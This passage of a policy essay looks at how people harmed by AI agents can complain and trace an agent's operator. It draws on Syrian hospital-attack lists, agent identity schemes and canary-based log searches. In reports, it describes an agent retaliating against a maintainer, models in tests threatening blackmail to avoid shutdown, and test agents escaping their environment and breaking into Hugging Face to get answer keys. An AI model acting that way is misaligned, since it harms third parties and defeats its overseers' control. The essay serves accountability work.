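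The Board received nothing to corroborate the claim about Rakaya and found that the centre was providing health care when the bomb fell. It also received no information about military positions near Kafr Nabutha or Ariha. Physicians for Human Rights' *UN Probe into Syrian Hospital Attacks "Doomed from the Start"* (2020) interprets the summary as confirming that all three medical sites were working when attacked. This is less clear for Kafr Nabutha, since iNFOnews reports that the staff had evacuated it before it was damaged. Even when a hospital is misused for military purposes, the Geneva Conventions normally require an attacker to give a warning and allow time for the misuse to stop. The Century Foundation found no evidence that Russia or Syria had ever tried to give such a warning.

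### Did the attackers use the list?

An attacker may bomb a listed hospital without having received the notice, despite having received it, or by using it to plan the attack. Critics of the UN system often treat these accusations as one, but the evidence for each is quite different.

Notice may well have failed to reach the Syrian air force, which relied on Russia to pass it on, but that cannot explain what Russian pilots did. Russia had held the Kafr Nabl hospital's coordinates for about fifteen months when its aircraft bombed the hospital on 5 May. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told reporters that the UN had supplied twelve false coordinates in July 2019 alone, and that these were only the ones Russia had had time to check. So someone on the Russian side was reading the list, though the officers who planned the strikes may not have been.

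The best-supported explanation for the Russian strikes is that Russia received the notice and ignored it. OCHA sent formal notes about six attacks on listed sites or movements in 2019. Turkey had replied by the end of July, but Russia had not. Lowcock had also asked Russia what it did with the coordinates and was still hoping for a fuller answer.

The remaining accusation is that the attackers picked their targets from the list. The Board did not find that the list had guided any strike, and the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre complains that the Board never took up the question. Syrian health workers told The Times that the list had become a target menu. Al-Khalil said that the bombing became more precise after his colleagues shared their coordinates. Lowcock pointed out in May 2019 that listed sites that were not hospitals had not been attacked. This suggests that someone was selecting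 hospitals, but an attacker with good reconnaissance would have produced the same pattern without the list. The ground controller's coordinates for Nabad al Hayat could likewise have come from a drone rather than the list.

There is also evidence against the idea that attackers used the list to find targets. Of roughly 120 attacks on health care in Syria in 2018, only a handful struck listed sites. Errors in the list are stronger evidence. The Times looked into two bombed medical sites and found that the coordinates on file were about 240 metres off for one and 765 metres off for the other. The bombs had hit the real buildings, so in those two cases the attackers cannot have aimed by the list alone. They might still have used it as a lead and found the exact spot from the air.

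Russian or Syrian targeting records would settle whether the list was misused. Without them, comparing how often attackers hit listed hospitals and similar unlisted ones would help, but the published counts do not include the number of similar hospitals that stayed off the list. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre calls the evidence of misuse strong. It looks weaker than that, but it is certainly strong enough to worry a doctor deciding whether to send in an address.

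### Whether to tell a hostile party anything

The argument for sharing is that it removes the excuse of ignorance. Defense One's *Why Is Russia Undermining International Efforts in Syria?* (2020) describes this as the main purpose the Syrian list served.

Lawyers have since used the shared coordinates in a case against Russia, which survivors of the 5 May attack on Kafr Nabl brought before the UN Human Rights Committee in May 2024. *Russia's Attack on Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital*, by two members of the case team (McAvoy and Murray, 2024), explains how investigators examined 102 pieces of online material and traced four plumes of smoke to the hospital and its immediate surroundings. This indicated at least four strikes, but it could not prove that the pilots meant to hit a hospital, since footage seldom reveals what an attacker knows. The notice to Russia helps to show what it knew. *Hospital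 Attacks in Syria*, by the Open Society Justice Initiative, summarises the argument that Russia deliberately attacked a hospital whose coordinates the UN had given it.

Such evidence is slow to produce results. The survivors filed their case five years after the attack. Bashar al-Assad was convicted in Syria only in 2026, after he had lost power. He was tried in his absence (Abdulghany and Roth, 2026, *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow*). The prospect of being caught did not stop the attacks at the time either. Physicians for Human Rights documented 11 more attacks on health facilities between the launch of the Board's inquiry and its report. Russia responded to the report by leaving the notification system in June 2020. Nebenzia said that Russia would rely on its own intelligence to avoid hitting civilians, according to Sputnik (2020), a Russian state news service.

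The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre argues against sharing locations, because once Syria had declared every hospital in Idlib a military site, the UN had to expect Syria to use any location it received to attack. The centre cites Hamza al-Khatib, a doctor who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo in 2016. When a UN representative asked for the hospital's coordinates, al-Khatib asked whether the UN would blame Russia if Russia then bombed it. The representative would not promise that, so al-Khatib refused to share them, and he believes this is why the hospital survived. One surviving hospital proves little, but he was right to ask, because a record of what Russia knew is useful only if someone is prepared to act on it.

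The risk of listing a site depends largely on what the hostile party already knows. Lowcock told the Security Council about a surgeon at Idlib Central Hospital, a listed site, and added that everyone knew where the hospital was. Such a hospital reveals almost nothing by listing itself, and it gains evidence. Other clinics had moved into caves and reinforced basements and taken down their red crescents so that pilots would not find them. An accurate entry on the list could remove their only protection.

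### What a complaint gives away

A person deciding whether to complain about an AI agent has to consider that a hostile operator could use the complaint against them. The operator can learn from it who objects, how to reach them, and what hurts them most. Even a reply with no details confirms that someone reads messages sent to that address. The operator can then increase the harassment, publish the complaint, or target any weakness it describes.

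The agent may do these things without being told to. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh after he only closed its request. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models managed a fictional company's email and learned from it that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose him. The tests show that a model can use private details from its inbox against a person who threatens its task. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the scenario left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown and newer models have since replaced them.

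Complainants have one advantage over the Syrian hospitals, though. An attacker had to know a hospital's location to avoid hitting it, but that same information made the hospital vulnerable. The operator of an agent can usually fix a problem without information that would expose the complainant. For example, an operator can take down a post without knowing who asked or why it hurt them.

Suppose that a recruitment firm's agent keeps emailing a nurse about jobs, at her work address, after she has asked it to stop. Her manager has seen the emails and now thinks she is about to resign. A relay, an intermediary that passes complaints on without revealing who sent them, could rewrite hers like this:

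| Part of the complaint | What the nurse might write | What the relay sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her name, ward and private phone number | Case 318, and the relay's address for replies |
| Conduct | All 14 emails, with her answers | The times of the 14 emails, and the address they went to |
| Harm | Her manager thinks she is leaving | Continuing harm to one person; the relay holds the details |
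| Request | "Please leave me alone" | No more messages to this address; confirm by 6 p.m. |

The firm still sees her work address, which it needs to stop the emails and which the agent already had. The firm does not learn that her job is at risk or how to reach her privately.

### Safeguards and their costs

A relay takes time and can make mistakes, as OCHA did when it passed on coordinates in Syria. It also collects the names of everyone who has complained, so a single break-in could expose them all. A case number does little to hide who complained when an agent has harmed only one person. If Shambaugh had complained anonymously about the post, the operator would have guessed who it was.

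Saying less protects the complainant, but it makes the complaint harder to act on. An operator who reads only that "one person" suffers "continuing harm" may doubt the complaint or be unable to find the fault in the logs. Articles of War raises the possibility of obscuring a humanitarian site's exact location, which has the same drawback, since a pilot cannot easily avoid a building that might be anywhere in a town. A relay can partly solve this problem by disclosing information in stages. It would first send enough for the operator to stop the conduct, then give more only if the operator asks a specific question and the complainant agrees to answer it.

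Complainants can also choose who receives what. Lowcock promised to pass OCHA's information about attacks to UN war crimes investigators, but only where the people who had supplied it consented. A complaint form could ask for separate consent to share information with the operator, the model vendor, the hosting platform and the police. However, anyone left out can later say they never knew, and may be the only party able to stop the agent quickly. If the nurse keeps the complaint from the recruitment firm, she has to hope that the vendor can identify the responsible customer and is willing to step in.

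Keeping a dated receipt with a neutral party gives a complainant some of what the Kafr Nabl survivors got from the UN's records. The neutral party stores the complaint, the time it was sent and any acknowledgement. It can give the operator a short digital fingerprint computed from the full version, so that any later change to the text can be detected. If the dispute reaches a court, the nurse can prove what she wrote that day without having shown the firm her private details at the time. Dates also help expose retaliation by showing whether the conduct got worse after the operator read the complaint. The relay could also use a different reply address for each recipient. If abuse then arrives at an address that only the recruitment firm had, it is fairly clear that the firm leaked it.

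Receipts do not stop harm while it is happening, and storing them securely costs money. They may also deter the people who are supposed to sign them. Russia's departure after the Board's report is consistent with that concern, though Russia blamed false information. An operator can likewise ignore a relay that keeps records, unless a vendor or platform makes cooperation a condition of service.

The last safeguard is to keep complaints out of the agent's own input. The operator can set up a mailbox that a person reads and the agent cannot open. Otherwise the agent might answer the complaint, publish it, or pass on a mild summary to its operator, much as MJ Rathbun's operator heard of the trouble only through the agent. But a separate mailbox slows the response. An agent that read the nurse's request could stop within seconds, while a person might not see it until Monday.

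The operator can recover most of that speed by letting the relay add her address to a list of people the agent must not contact. The agent sees the address and the prohibition, but nothing about her manager. This only works if operators set it up. Many people who run an agent at home have given it access to their whole mailbox, and someone writing to them can't tell whether the agent will be able to read the message.

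### Choosing a route

The choice of route depends on whether the operator seems hostile, whether the complaint contains anything that could be used against its sender, and who will read it. A person with a complaint can go down this list and take the first line that fits:

1. Complain only to an authority, such as the vendor, the platform, a regulator or the police, and ask it not to forward the complaint, if the operator might endanger someone or seems to intend the harm. Threats, demands for money, and conduct that worsened after an earlier objection are all signs of this.
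2. Complain through a relay if the complaint would reveal anything usable that the operator and the agent do not already have, or if the agent may be reading the mailbox.
3. Complain directly if the complaint reveals nothing new and a human being will read it.

The nurse's case fits the second line. If the agent's next email mentions her manager, her case moves to the first. If there is no relay, she can ask the platform or vendor to act as one and pass on only the shortened version.

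A complainant often cannot tell whether an operator is careless or malicious. Going to an authority first may waste a day if the operator would have apologised within the hour, and a day can matter a great deal when a harm spreads quickly. But the nurse cannot take back anything the firm has read, and she can still write to it tomorrow if the vendor does nothing. When in doubt, she should therefore contact the vendor first, unless the delay would harm her more than anything the operator could learn from her complaint.

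## Finding out who operates the agent

Harmed third parties have to know which operator, vendor or platform to approach before they can complain, and even a company with its own security team can fail to find out. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and analysed more than 17,000 of their actions, but it couldn't tell whose agents they were. OpenAI was running them and did not know they had left its test environment.

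### How Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection

The agents were taking part in an internal test of how well OpenAI's models can attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company meant them to have no internet access, but they gained it on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
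|---|---|---|
| 9 to 13 | Agents attack and enter its systems | The tests run as usual |
| 16 | Announces the intrusion, with the attacker unknown | |
| 17 | Receives an enquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | | A monitoring tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own research systems, and staff start stopping the tests |
| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI asks about | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realises that the two incidents may be one |
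| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 | | Has shut down all work involving the main model's family, apart from one copy it finds on 29 July |
| 25 | | Stops all training and use of the main model |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether a vendor was hosting the model or the attacker was running it privately. Without a vendor to contact, it reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public.

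OpenAI read the news and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only because it was worried about data it kept there. The two companies were now in contact and could have solved the case, but neither had any reason to compare records. The alert on 19 July did not change this at first because it concerned strange activity inside OpenAI's own network.

The two companies made the connection by chance. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had stored files, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen the same two. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair. It is also the most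 instructive detail for attribution, which means linking an observed action to the agent, account and operator behind it. A distinctive piece of text that both companies had on record settled the question of who was behind the intrusion.

The delay did Hugging Face little further damage because the attack on it had ended on 13 July. But agents in the same kind of test kept running for three days after the public announcement, and on 19 July some of them took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If Hugging Face had been able to reach the testers on 16 July, the testers could have stopped the tests before that happened.

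Knowing the source of a problem is not always enough to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged unusual network activity, and staff had correctly traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Published accounts disagree slightly on the dates, but the differences don't affect the order of events. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (*Fortune*, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives "Thursday 8th", although that Thursday was the 9th. METR, a research institute that reviewed the incident independently, counted a six-day period, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems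 to 11 to 13 July. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the count starts when the agents reached the internet, began preparing the attack, or got in. Willison's timeline, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, also lists the customer enquiry under 16 July, while OpenAI's report puts it on the 17th.

### When only the operator can know

Hugging Face at least knew something had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) later reported that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services and said it would notify the services' owners.

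The announcement prompted Anthropic, a rival, to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic notified them on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and three days later it was still trying to contact the third. A complaint channel alone could not have helped these organisations, because they depended on the operator to check its logs and tell them about the break-ins.

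It was also not obvious who the operator was. Anthropic's tests used an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, and a misunderstanding between the two had left the internet connection open. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Meta model had broken into an outside system in the same way, and that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. A victim might trace the traffic to a contractor and still not know which developer's model had sent it.

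### Attaching an identity in advance

Identifying agents before they act can avoid this kind of detective work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes two tools for this. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal identity, meaning a person or company that can be taken to court. An agent ID labels a particular agent and can include information such as the system it runs on. MJ Rathbun's name, website and account together worked much like an agent ID, but nothing linked them to a person.

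An agent's operator could be identified in the same way as a car's owner. Anyone can write down a car's number plate, but only an official with a reason can look up the owner. For an agent, the public might see a reference number and a contact address, while a registry or vendor keeps the operator's name.

Publishing the name as well would let someone who has been harmed identify the operator faster. It would also expose everyone who uses an agent for private purposes, such as asking clinics about an illness or applying for jobs without telling an employer. Keeping the name sealed protects these people, but the injured person must then wait for the registry to answer.

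For agents that use the web, the most advanced scheme is a cryptographic signature on each request. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the name they give in a line of text called the user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose something harder to fake:

1. The company running the agent creates a pair of digital keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address on its own website.
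2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request it sends, and adds a pointer to the published key.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds the secret key.

This scheme is often called Web Bot Auth. Its use for complaints is limited because the signature generally identifies the company that hosts the agent, not the customer who gave it the task. If a signed agent flooded a clinic's online booking form, the clinic would learn which company to contact and could quote the exact times of the requests. It would have much more information than Shambaugh had, but would still need the company to find the customer.

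People harmed by an agent often cannot see its signature. Many websites leave the checking to a content-delivery network, a company that carries their traffic. Akamai, one such network, checks the signature and lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. When an agent posts an accusation on a blog, the blog's host may receive a signed request, but the person accused sees only the post. The scheme does not cover phone calls or emails.

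### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents had adopted any of this by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December. Seven published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six were built to look like an ordinary person's browser. For 21, the researchers found no documentation of whether the agent tells people it is an AI.

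The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, and the researchers did not test how the agents behave. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose what they are even though this isn't mentioned in their documentation. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The index also covers well-known commercial products, which are probably easier to trace than an agent someone has set up at home. Even so, Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a program copying their content.

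Signing has spread since then. In February 2026 the fraud-prevention company Fingerprint announced that it could recognise signed agents from OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser, according to Financial IT's *Fingerprint Launches Signed AI Agent Ecosystem To Identify Authorized Agentic AI* (2026). Manus also appears in the index, so it either began signing early in the year or had not documented that it did. Other companies run their own agents on AgentCore and Browserbase, which puts one more company between the signature and the operator.

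Google introduced a user-agent name for its agents in March and published instructions for checking their signatures in May. It still calls the feature experimental. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says only some of the agents' requests are signed and advises websites to keep using their older checks too.

The scheme is still a draft. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group had taken it on by September, according to the references in *terms.txt* (2026), a separate proposal for how websites could set conditions for visiting agents. A broader effort, the Agent Name Service, is meant to do for agents what the domain name system does for websites. The Linux Foundation launched it as a project only on 10 November (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*).

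A website can therefore identify some agents from some large companies, if their operators want it to. None of these schemes would have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI had no reason to prepare signatures for agents that it believed were offline. An unsigned request is also no proof of who sent it. Websites could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but this would block many harmless agents and still admit any that pass for human visitors.

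### Tracing an agent through the vendor's logs

If an agent carries no identification, someone has to trace it after the harm has begun. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace any agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor's logs already link text to accounts. To find the right entry, someone would put something recognisable into what the agent reads, and the vendor would search its logs for it.

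Suppose that an AI voice agent keeps ringing the clinic's urgent line and conceals its number. The clinic reports this to its phone company, whose abuse team has an arrangement with the main vendors. Tracing the agent would take four steps:

1. **Place the signal.** The abuse team chooses some distinctive content, and the receptionist works it into the conversation the next time the agent rings.
2. **Request a search.** The team notes that the agent heard this content at 10:15. It asks each vendor to search its logs from 10:13 to 10:17.
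3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in those four minutes. A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent, such as a phone call. The vendor does the search itself, so the abuse team does not see what other customers wrote.
4. **Find the account.** A vendor that finds matching sessions ranks them and looks up the accounts behind them. It can act against an account itself or pass the result to the abuse team for further investigation.

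The narrow window keeps the search manageable because the vendor has to check only its logs from that time.

Placing the signal is easy if the agent accepts messages or keeps coming back to the same victim, as it does here. It is harder if the agent approaches each person only once, because the abuse team has to guess whom it will contact next and place the signal there in advance. A wrong guess does not implicate anyone, but it produces no result.

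### Exact text and meaning

Chocron and colleagues use two kinds of signal, which they call canaries. One kind, an exact-text signal, is a string unlikely to occur anywhere else, such as a made-up order number in an email. The vendor searches for that exact string. One match is normally enough, because a long random code will not appear in an unrelated session by accident.

An exact-text signal can get lost even if the operator is not hiding anything. The clinic's receptionist could read out a code, but the agent's speech recognition might get a digit wrong. Other agents shorten a web page before passing it to the model, and the code may be in the part they drop.

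A meaning-based signal survives such changes because it consists of what the content is about or how someone expresses it. The receptionist might sound irritated, mention building works, ask the caller to slow down, answer one question with another, and apologise for a bad line. Most of this will remain if the agent's software paraphrases the call. The vendor uses a trained classifier to judge whether each feature is present in a session.

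Many callers hear an irritated receptionist, so no single feature identifies anyone, and the method relies on a combination. The abuse team starts with a list of *n* features and secretly picks *k* of them at random. The vendor reports a match if it finds at least *m* of those *k* in the same session. With a list of 30 features, there are 142,506 different sets of five.

Requiring fewer than all *k* allows for features that the classifier misses, and requiring more than one excludes most coincidences. If each feature turned up by chance in one session in ten, independently of the others, the probability of finding at least three of the chosen five in an unrelated session would be:

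10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is a little under 1%. Raising *m* to four would cut it to about 0.05%, but the vendor would then miss the right session more often.

### How well it worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tried the method in three settings, without using any vendor's real logs. They used a language model to generate 200,000 twelve-turn conversations, then rewrote some of the human messages to include the chosen features. For the web, they put signals into 10,000 real pages from a public archive. They also built an agent that tried to solve fifteen hacking exercises, and placed signals in the practice websites it attacked.

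The search for exact-text signals found every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier placed in the hacking exercises' server responses. On web pages, the result depended on where the code was. The visible codes charted in the paper still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time when a language model condensed the page first.

The results for meaning-based signals were more mixed. In each setting below, the researchers picked five features.

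| Setting | Unmarked sessions or pages checked | Features required | Marked ones found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | About 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even false-match rates that look small would produce many false matches at a large vendor, which handles many sessions at once. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the clinic's four minutes, a 1.5% rate would match about 150 unrelated conversations along with the right one. For web pages, the figure would be over 1,000. A vendor's staff could not fairly suspend 150 customers to stop one of them.

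Stricter rules reduce false matches but also lower the detection rate. Requiring all five features on web pages reduced false matches to 2.0%, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages. Requiring six of nine features in a conversation reduced the false-match rate to 0.20% and the detection rate to 79.0%.

Repeating the test would probably help more. If the agent rings the clinic again the next day, the abuse team can use a new set of features and keep only the accounts that match both times. With two independent rounds at the original settings, about two innocent conversations in 10,000 would match twice, and the team would still find the right account about 93% of the time. The rounds may not be entirely independent, since a customer whose agents speak to many irritated receptionists could match more than once. A second round is also possible only if the agent calls again,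 and the clinic has to put up with that call.

The figures are provisional for other reasons too. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find features, and the researchers did not correct for this. The 150 hacking sessions are also too few for a precise estimate, because a single false match changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. An operator determined not to be found can also reduce the detection rate by altering what the agent reads, though this usually makes the agent work less well.

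If the operator is careless, the exact-text method is good enough to act on. A vendor should treat a meaning-based match as a lead and check what the agent was doing before taking any action on the account.

### Where the trail can end

The method cannot trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware, and capable models can run this way. When vendors' safeguards blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack with commercial models, its staff used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own machines. The method can still trace an agent whose openly available model runs on a hosting company's servers, because that company has logs too.

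Lopez describes a more extreme possibility, in which an agent copies itself to a rented server and pays for it with its own funds, so that it no longer has an operator. Nobody has documented such a case.

Some operators, including MJ Rathbun's, use several vendors. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports another example. Whoever requests a search has to send it to every vendor that might be involved, and only the vendor whose model read the signal will find it. That one match is enough to identify an account. But if the vendor suspends the account, the operator can carry on with the others, so the requester may need to tell the other vendors what the search found.

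The account may also belong to someone other than the operator. A company that sells appointment software might use a single vendor account for all its customers. The vendor would then identify the software company, which would have to search its own records for the customer whose agent rang the clinic. The account holder may even be another victim, if a thief is using their credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied partly on credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online.

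Time matters because vendors do not keep their logs forever. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the text that customers sent through its API for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and it let approved customers opt out of this retention. An agent working under such an exemption might leave no text to search when a request arrived. Longer retention would make more agents traceable, but it would also let thieves or courts obtain more private text.

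Within the retention period, a victim can sometimes trace an agent without planting anything. Any long passage that is unique within the search window can serve as an exact-text signal. For example, if a person wrote a three-sentence reply to an agent's email last Tuesday, the vendor can search for those sentences. The stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case served much the same purpose, although nobody had planned it.

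Vendors would also have to search their own activity. The agents at Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test, so searching only customer accounts would not have found them.

### Who may ask for a search

Under the proposal, only an authorised body could ask a vendor for a search, so the clinic or any other victim would have to go through one. This could be a police force, a platform's abuse team, an infrastructure company or another accountable organisation acting for victims. The vendor would verify who is asking, limit the number of requests, keep a record for auditors, and not tell the operator about the search.

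These restrictions exist because the method identifies whoever read something, whether or not they did anything wrong. A stalker could put a code in a message to find out who runs an anonymous account, if that person uses an agent to read the account's mail. A company could place a code on a page that interests its critics, and a government might place one on a page about a protest.

Police have run similar searches. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, they got a warrant requiring Google to identify people who had searched for the address of the house. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the results because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not approve such warrants in general. A search for an agent would cover a shorter period, but meaning-based signals would bring in more uninvolved people.

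Operators can also have good reasons to remain anonymous. Someone might use an agent to publish evidence against an employer, and the employer might well call it harassment. Courts in several US states require anyone seeking to unmask an anonymous speaker to first present evidence for the claim and try to notify the speaker. A vendor that handed over names whenever a platform's abuse team asked would bypass that protection, and the operator could not object because the proposal keeps the search secret from them.

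If only the police could request an operator's identity, most victims would not learn it. Few police forces would investigate unwanted calls to a clinic, and those that did might not request the logs before they were deleted. Letting platforms and phone companies make requests is much faster, but they would need to be willing to spend time on people who may not be their customers.

Much of this conflict disappears if finding the account and revealing its owner are separate decisions. The clinic wants the calls to stop, which doesn't require knowing the owner's name. The vendor could find the account and forward the complaint to its owner at an abuse team's request, but disclose the name only under a court order. The main harm from a false match would then be a puzzling email to an innocent customer. Suspending the account should require stronger evidence, such as a second match or a check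 of what the agent said in the call.

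## Where to send a complaint and how people learn the address

The clinic had a phone company willing to ask vendors for help, but most people who object to an agent's conduct will have to choose where to complain and find the address themselves. They could write to the operator, the model vendor, the platform where the harm appears, or an organization that takes reports about many companies, such as a consumer protection agency or an industry body.

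| Recipient | What it can see | What it can stop | How fast, once the right person reads the complaint | Interest in acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own instructions, and whatever records it keeps of the agent's work | The whole agent | Minutes | May never have wanted the harm, but does want the task done |
| Model vendor | Text that passed through its model, if it can find the account | That account's use of its model | Minutes to suspend an account; hours or days to find it | Bans abuse and dislikes bad publicity, but the operator pays it |
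| Platform | The post, message or call, and the account it came from | That content and that account | Hours or days | Wants to keep its users, but moderators cost money |
| Public or shared desk | What complainants and companies tell it | Usually nothing directly, though a regulator may be able to order a change or sue | Weeks to years | Exists to take complaints, but has a great many of them |

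The times are rough estimates, because there is little published data on how quickly anyone answers complaints about agents.

A complainant often needs to contact more than one of these recipients, because the company that can stop the conduct may not be the one that can undo its effects. In Shambaugh's case, GitHub could have removed the post, but the agent could have published it again somewhere else. A vendor that suspended the operator's account would have left the post online. Only the operator could have both stopped the agent and removed the post.

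The recipients also differ in how much reason they have to believe a complaint. A small company may depend heavily on an agent that finds it customers, so whoever reads the complaint has a strong reason to decide that it is exaggerated. A vendor loses much less by suspending one account, and it may have received complaints about the same account from other people, each of whom thought they were the only one. But it gains little from investigating carefully for someone who pays it nothing, and sending a standard reply takes little effort.

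If a complainant writes to several recipients at once, each may assume that another is dealing with the matter, and the complainant's details are shared more widely. It seems better to ask each recipient for the one thing it can do and to say who else has been asked. The nurse's relay could ask the recruitment firm to stop the emails, and tell the firm's email provider that it will request a block if the emails continue after 6 p.m. Both messages would quote case 318.

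### Abuse mailboxes and registration records

The internet already has several ways to publish an address for complaints. In 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force issued a list of standard mailbox names and reserved "abuse" for complaints about how people on a network behave. Anyone who gets unwanted messages from a company's domain can write to that domain's "abuse" mailbox without looking up the address. Many organisations follow this convention, but many others don't.

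A complainant who has no domain name may be able to use an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Five regional registries publish records of who holds each block of these addresses, usually with an abuse mailbox. If an agent flooded the clinic's booking site, the clinic's web host could find the IP address in its logs, look up the record and write to the mailbox. If the agent ran on a rented server, the complaint would reach the company that owns the server and knows who rents it. If it ran on a home computer, as OpenClaw agents often do, the complaint would reach the household's internet provider.

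The registries check these mailboxes with varying care. The registry for Europe and the Middle East tests each one at least once a year, mainly to see whether it accepts mail. The registry for Asia and the Pacific sends a message every six months with a link that somebody has to follow. The second check is more useful because a mailbox can keep accepting mail for years after people stop reading it. Neither check shows that anybody acts on the complaints.

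Domain names have public records too. These used to include the owner's name and address, but registrars, the companies that sell domain names, have hidden most personal details since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, still requires registrars to provide an email address or web form that forwards messages to the owner without identifying them. This is the kind of relay the nurse needed, and it already operates on a very large scale, though owners can ignore the messages.

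All of this helps people who can see an IP address or a domain name. Someone who answers a phone call from an agent sees neither, and someone who reads a post about themselves on a large platform sees only the platform's domain.

### The security.txt file

Website owners can also publish contact details on the site itself. Security.txt, standardised in 2022, is a short text file that lists where to report security flaws. Owners put it in the same place on every site, so a researcher or a program can check for it without searching. The standard requires only an expiry date, preferably less than a year away, and at least one contact, which can be an email address, a phone number or a web page. Owners can also add their preferred languages and a link to their policy on reports.

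The expiry date in a security.txt file is the part most worth copying for agents. An ordinary contact page can go out of date without any visible sign, but anyone who opens an expired file can see that nobody has checked it lately.

An intruder who takes over a site can replace the file's contact with their own, so the standard recommends that owners digitally sign the file. The file is meant for security researchers, so a person whose gym reservation an agent has cancelled would probably not think to look for it. The security staff who read the reports may also have no authority over the agent.

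### Signs at US rail crossings

At rail crossings in the United States, a blue sign gives a phone number and the crossing's identification number (six digits and a letter), so drivers don't have to look anything up. Federal rules have required these signs at most crossings since September 2015. Each approach must normally have one, with letters at least an inch high on a reflective surface and wording that explains what the phone number is for.

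Under the same rules, the railroad that directs the trains must run the phone line or hire a call service that can reach the railroad immediately. If a caller reports a failed warning signal or a car stuck on the track, the railroad must promptly contact the trains authorised to pass through the crossing and alert the police. Where several railroads direct trains over the same crossing, they must choose one to take the calls, so a driver doesn't have to work out whose train is coming. The railroad must record each report and its response, and keep the record for a year.

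The crossing number matters as much as the phone number, because the railroad needs to know where to stop trains and a driver with a stalled car may not know the name of the road. An agent ID could similarly identify the agent in a complaint, provided the person harmed could see it.

It is hard to tell how many collisions the signs prevent. Railroads keep their call records for federal inspectors and don't have to publish totals. Crossings had roughly 2,000 collisions a year before the signs became compulsory, and the number has stayed near that since. This is only weak evidence against the signs, because many collisions involve drivers who try to beat the train or don't notice it, and nobody could phone in time to prevent those. Even when a car is stuck, a freight train at 55 miles an hour can need a mile or more to stop, so a call in the last minute comes too late.

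The signs at railroad crossings work partly because a crossing stays in one place and the railroad is easy to identify. An AI agent may send a message to anyone, so its operator would have to put the complaint address in every message or post, much as driverless-car companies give emergency crews a phone number.

### Vendors' own reporting forms

Few of the reporting channels open in 2026 were designed for third parties harmed by an AI agent. The vendors' forms come closest, since an outsider can use them and the vendor can suspend an account. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, including four forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each form takes reports only about that company's own systems. Three are for security vulnerabilities, and the fourth, OpenAI's Report Content form, covers safety incidents more broadly.

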